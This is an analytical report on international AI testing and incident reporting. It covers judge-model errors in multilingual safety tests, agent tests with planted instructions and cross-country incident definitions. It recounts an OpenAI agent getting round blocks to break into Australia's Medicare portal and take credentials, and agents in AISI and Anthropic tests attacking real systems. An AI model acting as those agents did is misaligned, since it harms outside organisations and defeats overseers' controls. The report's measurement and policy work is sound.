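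The Paris exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). A judge model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people then graded the answers in their own languages.

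Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages, so the exercise mostly compared languages and graders rather than laboratories. Low scores in Korean, for example, could mean that the model is less safe in Korean or that the Korean graders are stricter. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The rest, up to a fifth, may come from the graders.

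The judge model and the human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge rated it safe because of the warning. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge wrongly rated the password as not leaked.

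The rate at which a judge disagrees with people limits how wrong its pass rate can be. Suppose that out of N answers, the judge passes *a* answers that people fail and fails *b* answers that people pass. The judge's pass rate then differs from the human one by (*a* − *b*)/N, and the disagreement rate, *d*, is (*a* + *b*)/N. Since the size of *a* − *b* can't be larger than *a* + *b*, the error in the pass rate can't exceed *d*. The error equals *d* when all the mistakes are in the same direction, and it is zero when *a* and *b* are equal.

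In Japan's results for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, every mistake about acceptability went the same way:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Disagreement about acceptability | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Unacceptable answers the judge missed | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 |

For both models, the judge overstated the pass rate by the full amount of its disagreement with people. Testing more prompts wouldn't correct this, because errors in the same direction don't average out. A low disagreement rate can also mislead. The judge agreed with people on over 95% of Model 2's answers but missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable ones, and the miss rate matters more for a safety standard.

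Human graders found that both models' results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. Judge error does not affect this finding, because the human grades took precedence, but an institute that used only the judge would struggle to reproduce it. The judge's error could be as large as 18.9 points in Japanese and 15.0 in Telugu, enough to hide or create a difference of 10 to 15 points. In Korean the limit is 6.7 points, so some of the difference should still be detectable. The judge also makes errors in English, so the error in a comparison could be as large as the sum of the two languages' rates. These limits may be too pessimistic, because they also count disagreements over whether an answer was a refusal. Overall disagreement in French was 8.3%, but France found only 3% disagreement on acceptability.

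The check against human grades that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends can also help correct a pass rate. In Japan's figures for Model 1, the judge passes every acceptable answer and about 49% of the unacceptable ones. If it passes 85% of a new batch, the true rate is about 70%, because 70% plus 49% of the remaining 30% is about 85%. For Model 2, the judge passes 63% of unacceptable answers, so the same 85% corresponds to a true rate of about 59%. A correction worked out on one model can therefore be quite wrong for another, so institutes need fresh human grades for each model and language.

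Human grades are also an imperfect reference. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts and knew which model had written each answer, and this may have pulled their grades towards the judge's. Most languages had few graders and little cross-checking.

### Agents in nine languages

The Vancouver exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member of the Network as a participant except the United States, which is also missing from the Paris list. So the pilot is the only one of the three exercises that compared the American institute's results with anyone else's.

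To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless but contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it followed the planted instruction or refused the harmless task. A third group was vague or risky in ways the user might not notice, and an agent could pass by asking for clarification.

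Model A, a larger closed model, passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between about 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for every model or type of task. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a pass rate of 46% has an expanded uncertainty of about eight points. If each language had used a separate sample of tasks, the pass rates in two languages would have to differ by about 11 points for En to exceed 1.

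They used translations of the same tasks, though, so the En formula is not quite right, as it assumes independent errors. Comparing the results task by task is more precise. South Korea did this for 239 pairs of English and Korean results:

- 62 passed in both languages
- 50 passed only in English
- 9 passed only in Korean
- 118 failed in both

The results were 47% in English and 30% in Korean, a difference of 17 points. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the expanded uncertainty of this difference is almost nine points. Matching the results by task reduces it to about six, because tasks that are hard in both languages no longer add noise. Matching requires the result for each task, so institutes have a good reason to publish these as well as the total, at least where the tasks themselves are not dangerous.

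The Farsi, Korean and French annexes to the report give Model A's English pass rate as 57.1%, 59.5% and 60% respectively, and do not explain the differences. Unclear cases may have been handled differently in each annex. The differences are small, but they arose within one exercise with shared instructions.

The overall pass rate also mixes different abilities. Canada's graders found that both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. Safeguards failed more clearly in Telugu. Both agents refused a request in English to pose as a phone company's customer service representative and send someone a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN, but complied when the request was in Telugu. These cases support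 France's recommendation to examine pass rates separately for each type of task.

Judging agents was harder than judging chat answers because a grader has to follow a series of actions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge model's verdicts differed from people's about 23% of the time on average, and the other's about 28%. At a 23% disagreement rate, a true pass rate of 46% could be measured as anywhere from 23% to 69%.

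The actual errors were probably smaller, because some cancelled out. But an average could then look reasonable while being wrong for each type of task. In Japan's comparison on English tasks, one judge put a model's pass rate 16 points too high on malicious tasks. On leak tasks with planted instructions, the same judge passed 28% of runs, while people passed 84%.

The exercise used two judges, which is better than common practice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings, found that studies commonly rely on one judge and trust its verdicts too readily. A second judge helps reveal doubtful cases, but two judges that are too lenient can agree and still be wrong.

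### Which settings changed the results

In the cybersecurity half, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking exercises. Cybench has 40 hard tasks and Intercode has 79 easier ones. All three testers began with the same set-up, running each model ten times on every task. Each then changed different settings, so the results show which settings matter rather than how closely the testers agree.

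| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls randomness | Raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Limit on text the agent could process and write | Doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
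| Prompt | Extra instructions about reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | Slightly lower scores, far more text used |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. So two countries that report a "cyber score" from different benchmarks are not measuring the same thing, however carefully they match their settings.

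The temperature result shows why matching one setting may not be enough. Model F had two further settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words, and Seah and colleagues suggest that these made it less sensitive to temperature. Two institutes could both report "temperature 1.0" and still run the model differently. The report is inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. Its detailed analysis names E, but its closing list of findings and UK AISI's summary name F. The detailed analysis is more convincing because it includes the measurements and a possible reason.

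Results also varied between attempts at the same task. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. An institute that tried each task only once would get a different set of successes if it repeated the test.

Problems with the test environment caused some of the models' failures. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it all ten times. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so it is unclear how much these problems lowered the scores. Countries that all ran this package could get closely matching results that were still wrong, so somebody also has to read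 the transcripts.

### When two graders are both right

Some disagreements remain even when nobody has made a mistake. In the Paris exercise, one prompt tested whether a model would help to misuse T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the prompt didn't work under Canadian law, because Eliot died in 1965 and copyright in his work expired there on 1 January 2016. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A model that prints the whole poem without permission could therefore pass in Canada and fail in Britain. More prompts or better-trained graders would not remove this difference.

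Vij and colleagues report that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers tended to avoid a blunt "no", which can seem impolite. The judge model often missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Counting only the refusals it detected would make the tested model look more compliant in Farsi than it was.

Translation can change the meaning of a test question. An English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", so the model answered a more innocent request in Malay.

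Shared grading rules reduce these problems only if people apply them in the same way. The Cantonese grader accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news. The guidelines allowed the answer because it included a warning, a rule the grader thought was questionable. In the same exercise, a grader rejected advice on DNA-testing a named person's hair, even though it included warnings.

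A standard could handle legal differences by separating what the model did from whether that was acceptable. Graders everywhere would record that the model printed the full poem, and each country would then apply its own law to that record. Institutes could use a comparison like those above to check whether their graders agree on what the model did, and governments could disagree about what is acceptable without casting doubt on the measurements. Recording what the model did still sometimes requires judgement. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the English grader thought they were too general to act on, and the French grader thought they were detailed enough.

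## Recording incidents so that reports from several countries can be combined

Countries that were not involved in an incident depend on written reports of it. They cannot repeat the incident, whereas an institute that doubts another country's test result can often rerun the test. What a report contains depends on the rules it was written under, so two countries may describe the same event differently.

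A case from 2026 raises most of these difficulties. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government almost three months later.

### What happened on the Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of an incident involving an experimental model. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model, which it did not plan to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way to get non-public access to the Medicare Statistics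 Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

The government gave a similar account. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks told the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

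OpenAI did not notice at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it searched back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts in parliament, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am: the agent breaks into the portal.
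- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally.
- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 pm: the agency's security staff find the email in a daily check.
- 15 September: they confirm that the flaw exists.
- About 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach.

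Albanese announced it on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, is among the accounts that put the delay at 84 days. That figure seems to mix time zones by counting from 18 June, the US date of the breach given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Counted in either country's time, the delay is 83 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it would matter a good deal under a three-day deadline.

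The company's account also changed. Its email of 10 September said that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The statement also apologises for how the company handled its response. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. Doing so is right for victims who need to close a security hole, but it means that the first version of a report in a database will often be wrong.

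### One event, several definitions

The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025 has 29 criteria for describing an event. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The Medicare breach is hard to classify under these definitions. Nobody seems to have lost money, health or privacy, which suggests a hazard, but an analyst who counts unauthorised access to government files as a harm in itself would call it an incident.

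American agencies draw the line elsewhere. On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident has four parts:

- One or more AI agents take an action.
- The action is significant.
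- Nobody instructed it.
- It compromises policies, controls or security measures that the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. These can be explicit or implicit.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

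The agencies also distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. A cybersecurity incident is identified by its target, a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. The Medicare breach was both, but an agent that made payments without permission could cause a control incident without any hacking.

The three definitions sort some simple invented events as follows.

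| Event | OECD terms | US control incident | US cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a website on its own and harms nobody | Hazard, or incident if the access itself counts as harm | Yes | Yes |
| An agent does the same because an attacker planted an instruction | The same | No, or not as the primary cause | Yes |
| An agent sends a false tip to the police, who ignore it | Probably a hazard | Yes, if the action is significant | Probably not |
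| A medical AI system works as its operator intended and injures a patient | Incident | No | No |

The American definition depends heavily on the word "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own severity scores, and they leave a section on such scores to future work. Until that section exists, two companies could experience the same event and reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

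OpenAI's account of the other Australian websites shows that these judgements can depend on small details. OpenAI's agents had also visited three of those websites, and Marles said in September that the visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI gave a fuller description four days after the government's announcement, and the last column applies the American definition to that description.

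| Website | What OpenAI's agents did | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Gained non-public access, ran commands, took files and credentials, wrote files | Yes |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials that the public map tool supplies to browsers, and received configuration data and logs | Doubtful |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results | Probably, since OpenAI wanted published statistics only |
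| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded public statistics, and tried and failed to bypass access controls | Arguable |

The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare is the hardest of these to classify. It was a near miss for the institute, because its defences held, but OpenAI's control meant to stop the agent from attacking websites had already failed when the agent made the attempt. One country could therefore file the event as a near miss and another as an incident, and both would be applying their definitions correctly. A database that merges the two labels needs to record whose controls each one refers to.

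### Why prompt injection is hard to classify

A prompt injection is an instruction, like those tested in the Vancouver exercise, that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, because an "adversarial source" directed them. They treat a backdoored model's actions, which are set off by a trigger somebody has hidden in the model, the same way. The agent's action is not the primary cause of a control incident in either case.

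The exclusion separates incidents that have different causes. If an attacker steered the agent, the developer should examine what the agent reads and how it distinguishes data from instructions. If the agent broke in on its own initiative, the fault is more likely to lie in its training or in the limits placed on it. Mixing the two in one dataset would also make it harder for researchers to measure how often agents depart from their instructions.

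The difference isn't visible when the event happens. If a security analyst at Services Australia had noticed strange commands arriving through the public reporting page at 4 am on 19 June, they would have looked the same whether the agent had generated them on its own, a malicious web page had supplied them, or a user had asked for them. To tell which, the analyst would have needed the agent's transcript and everything it had read beforehand, and only the developer has those.

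The developer may not know either, because attackers can change or delete the page that held the instruction, and a backdoor's trigger can look like ordinary text. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that conventional network monitoring may miss prompt injection and that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems' outputs vary.

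Some events result from both prompt injection and the agent's own decision. For example, a planted instruction might tell an agent to obtain a complete dataset, and the agent might then decide to break into a server to get it. The footnote that excludes prompt injection refers to the "primary cause", so people could disagree about whether it excludes a case like this.

The exclusion also gives developers some discretion, which they might welcome. If a company concludes that an injection caused an event, it no longer counts the event as a control incident, and the company itself holds the evidence for that conclusion. The TechRadar piece calls this a blind spot. Its author has an interest in wider definitions because Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism is valid. The event may still be recorded as a cybersecurity incident, perhaps by a different agency.

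To make reports easier to combine, reporters should record the action straight away and the cause separately, as "unknown", "suspected" or "confirmed", with the date of that judgement. Analysts can then exclude prompt injections when they study how agents behave and include them when they study what happens to victims. The cause in the Medicare case looks fairly clear, because OpenAI attributes the break-in to the model's difficulty in finding a figure and mentions no planted instruction.

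### Who has to report, and when

Speakers at the same workshop distinguished incident reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority about an event that meets some threshold, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others so that they can learn from one another. Formal reports tend to be quick and narrow, while shared information can be slower and more detailed, but the people who hold it choose what to pass on.

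National Law Review summarises the three American practices that concern reporting. A developer should notify the parties whose systems its agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It should meet its existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. The last practice is to give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

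Australia is moving towards a duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach, though it did not release the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date, although some headlines treated it as a new law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that national standards due by the end of the year should specify how companies notify the government, and that companies that report promptly can expect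 some protection from penalties.

| | US voluntary practices | Australia's planned rules |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Control incidents, besides anything existing law covers | Expected to include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents |
| Who reports | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | AI companies |
| To whom | Affected parties, then CAISSI and the NSA | Not settled |
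| Deadline | None that binds | Some fixed period, length not settled |
| Near misses | Included | Not settled |
| Confidentiality and protection | Silent on legal privilege | Some protection from penalties for timely reports |
| Status in December 2026 | Published 16 October 2026, voluntary | Recommendations accepted 10 November 2026, no duty in force |

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and China's rules each have their own scope. The US Senate is also considering a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

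### The Medicare case under different rules

In June 2026, Australian law imposed no specific duty to report AI incidents. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox, but that did not count as a formal report. An analyst who searched only for police investigations would miss an incident that the prime minister had raised with OpenAI's chief executive.

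Under the rules Australia is planning, the breach would almost certainly be reportable both as misaligned behaviour and as a cyber incident, but it is unclear when the reporting period would begin. The 72-hour period in the Senate bill serves here only as an illustration.

| Clock starts when | Deadline | OpenAI's email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The breach happens, 19 June | 22 June | 80 days late |
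| The developer has documented it, 12 August | 15 August | 26 days late |
| The victim confirms the flaw, 15 September | 18 September | In time |

A reporting deadline counted from the breach would have passed before OpenAI knew about it, while one counted from confirmation would have excused the delay that angered the Australian government. Counting from the developer's discovery seems the most workable, but it gives companies a reason not to look for breaches, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. The rule must also define when a report counts as delivered. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, half of a 72-hour reporting period, in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

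The American practices came out four months after the breach. If they had applied in June, the breach would clearly have met their definition of a control incident, because the agent acted during evaluation, nobody told it to break in, and OpenAI had wanted it to use published statistics. Under the practices, OpenAI should then have told Services Australia, as the affected party, and shared the case with CAISSI and the NSA. The government bodies named in National Law Review's summary are all American, so Australian officials would have heard about the breach because the victim was a government website. If the agent had broken into a private Australian company's systems instead, the practices might have led OpenAI to tell the US government and that company, but not the Australian government.

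The Senate bill would apply only if OpenAI counted as a large Pentagon supplier and "security incident" covered a break-in by a company's own agent at someone else's site. A definition written for attacks on the supplier could easily exclude such a break-in.

Whether the incident must be reported in the EU, California, New York or China would depend on a few facts. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so a duty tied to products on the market might not cover it, while a duty on developers of powerful models could. The breach exposed no known patient records, so it might fall below a threshold based on serious harm. The developer was American and the victim Australian, so a rule limited to harm within the jurisdiction's own territory would not cover the case. Anyone who checks these laws should record which fact decided whether the incident was reportable, because "not reportable" can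 mean that the event was minor, that the event happened elsewhere, or that the model was unreleased.

### The fields a report needs

The workshop's participants called for common formats and consistent terms. The OECD's criteria provide a general structure, and the Medicare case suggests which fields matter most to readers in another country.

- **An identifier for the event**, which every report about it shares, and a version number for each correction.
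- **Times with their time zone**: when the event began and ended, when the developer found it, and when each party heard.
- **What the agent did**, in plain words, before anybody labels it. "Ran commands on the server and read internal files" is more useful abroad than "control incident".
- **What its operator had told it to do**, and any limits on the task.
- **The cause**, marked unknown, suspected or confirmed.
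- **The model and its set-up**: version, tools, safeguards, internet access, and whether the event happened in training, testing or public use.
- **Who was affected, and where**, with each system listed separately.
- **Harm that occurred and harm that could have occurred**, in separate fields.
- **Which controls failed and which held**, and whose they were.
- **How the reporter knows**: from the agent's transcript, the victim's logs or someone else's account.
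- **What evidence survives**, who holds it and until when.
- **The rule behind the report**, including its definition of an incident and whether reporting was compulsory.

Every factual field also needs a "not yet known" option. OpenAI first reported by email that it had found no evidence that credentials had been accessed, but later confirmed in a statement that they had been. A form with only "yes" and "no" would record the first report as "no", and a country that imported that version and never updated it would keep the mistake.

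The victim's records are a useful check on the developer's. An agent's transcript shows what it tried to do, while the server's logs show what happened, and the agent cannot easily edit logs on somebody else's machine. But logs are kept for a limited time, and the TechRadar piece gives 90 days as a typical period. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only that long, those from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and about two days before the prime minister's office had heard. A request to preserve evidence therefore has to go out with the first notice, before anybody has worked out what kind of incident it is.

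Model details could come from government registries of AI systems, which list a system's purpose, inputs and responsible parties. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes linking incident reports to these registries. This would save reporters from typing the same description repeatedly and help analysts find incidents that involve the same system. It would have helped little in the Medicare case, because an experimental model inside a laboratory is unlikely to be in a public registry.

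### What is lost in translation

If an incident report lists what the agent did, who instructed it and what harm followed, a reader in any country can usually work out whether the event is an OECD hazard, an American control incident or neither. Countries that exchange only these labels lose any details that the sender's definition does not cover. For example, a record that contains only the word "hazard" does not show whether an agent acted on its own, and one that contains only "control incident" does not show whether anyone was hurt.

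The term "near miss" loses the most meaning when countries combine their reports. In American terms it means that an operator almost lost control of an agent. To a health regulator it would more naturally mean that a patient almost came to harm. If an agent takes over a test machine but affects nothing outside it, that is a full control incident in the first sense and perhaps not even a near miss in the second. Adding up near misses from countries that define the term differently therefore gives a total with no clear meaning.

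Merging reports can also change the number of events counted. OpenAI could describe its Australian activity as one incident, because one review found it, or as four, because it involved four websites. Australian officials treated one of the four as a breach. If their report and OpenAI's were entered in the same database without a shared identifier, the Medicare breach would appear twice. Counting differences like these may explain part of a gap described in the TechRadar article. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents acting without authorisation in training or testing, but the article's own tally was more than 80. Without a shared rule for where one event ends and the next begins, neither total shows how common such events are, and estimating risk from the counts is harder still.

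Government offices can also split one event across separate reports. NIST is considering a two-part revision of its incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, and Part B would possibly cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document covers agents that exceed their task during training and testing. Dividing the advice this way is reasonable because different people respond to each problem. But the Medicare breach belongs under more than one heading, and a foreign government that receives only the cybersecurity report would learn how the agent got in and perhaps nothing about why it tried.

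Companies also leave detail out of incident reports for legal reasons. National Law Review notes that the American practices do not mention legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate so that they can keep the results confidential. The explanation of the cause is often the most useful part of a report for another country, but it is also the part a company's lawyers have most reason to withhold. Australia's planned protection for prompt reports should help within Australia. It would not protect a company from a regulator in a third country that received the same report, so a developer may well write less once it knows that the report will be shared abroad.

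## Estimating risk from incident counts and test runs

Once countries combine their reports, somebody will quote the total in a negotiation. Its value as evidence depends on whether it is a count, a rate or a signal. A count is a number of events. For example, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from test environments or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A rate is a count divided by the number of occasions on which the event could have happened (the denominator). A signal is a case that deserves attention even if it has happened only once.

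Most AI incident databases don't record how much people use AI, so they can't be used alone to calculate incident rates. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in 500 agent runs but fairly reassuring in 500 million. It is also hard to choose a denominator, because users, conversations, tasks and hours all give different rates. An agent that works for 34 hours has far more chances to go wrong than a chatbot giving a one-line answer.

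### Ten runs in 122 and six in 141,006

Testers count their runs, so they can calculate a rate. Two rates from the summer of 2026 look wildly inconsistent.

The first comes from the British institute, AISI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that seven models attempted 122 times in total, on two simulated networks. In 10 runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task.

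The interval is too narrow because it assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The 8.2% is also an average across models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, in 43 attempts (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, in 35 attempts (3%). The other five models had none in 44 attempts. If Mythos 5 had made all 122 attempts at the same rate, AISI would have found about 25 such runs. Finding none in 44 attempts is also weak evidence that the other five models have a low rate. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 7% for 44 attempts.

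The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the models by their counts of unsanctioned actions (17 and 2), since AISI did not show that it had tested them under matching conditions. Dividing those counts by AISI's run totals gives rates, but the same problem remains because the faulty prompts may have affected one model more than another.

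The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them, or about 4 per 100,000. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left it open. The usual classifiers were also off in these runs.

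AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the differences between the two reviews can.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, even if it failed | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| Which runs | 122 attempts at one hard challenge | 141,006 evaluation runs with possible internet access |
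| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake, and the prompt denied it |
| Models | Seven, with Mythos 5 in 35% of runs | Claude models only |
| Review | Automated scan and expert reading | Search by an AI agent, which missed some transcripts |

The first difference alone may explain the gap. The most serious attempts in AISI's runs failed, so if AISI had counted only break-ins, as Anthropic did, its total might well have been zero. A count of zero in 122 runs is consistent with a rate of 4 per 100,000.

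Pooling the two sets gives 16 runs in 141,128, or about 11 per 100,000. This rate doesn't describe either set of tests, and it is close to Anthropic's only because Anthropic had over a thousand times as many runs as the other set.

### How the denominator changes the answer

In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The seventh run was not among the original 141,006, so "7 in 141,006" would be the wrong rate. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

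Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because the new denominator included a vast number of runs in which a break-in was unlikely, not because anything had become safer. A negotiator who wants a risk to look small can do the same thing without reporting anything false, so the first question about any rate is which runs it counts.

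A narrower denominator has the opposite effect, as the results for Mythos 5 show.

| Runs counted | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenge: unsanctioned action | 21% | 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's simulated task with no solution inside the permitted scope: severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Replays from one point in the GitHub attack: attack begun | 83% | 0–13% for three others |

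The replay figures come from Anthropic's October analysis, as described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). Replays start from a moment that investigators chose because something went wrong there, so high rates are expected. Comparisons along a row are more useful. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single automated grader, because a grader error is likely to affect both conditions.

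None of these numbers is a failure rate for products on the market. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, makes this point about the British figure, and it applies to Anthropic's too. The models were working on hacking tasks without their usual filters, and Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The figures aren't an upper limit for products either, because ordinary use involves far more runs, other kinds of tasks and some malicious users.

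### What reaches the databases

Outside the laboratory, an incident enters a database only if somebody notices it, decides to report it and reaches the people who keep the records. Some incidents are lost at each step. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have reported them.

Companies that do notice harm have reasons to keep quiet about it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a written record of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The AI Incident Database, a public collection that McGregor founded, relies on submissions from outsiders.

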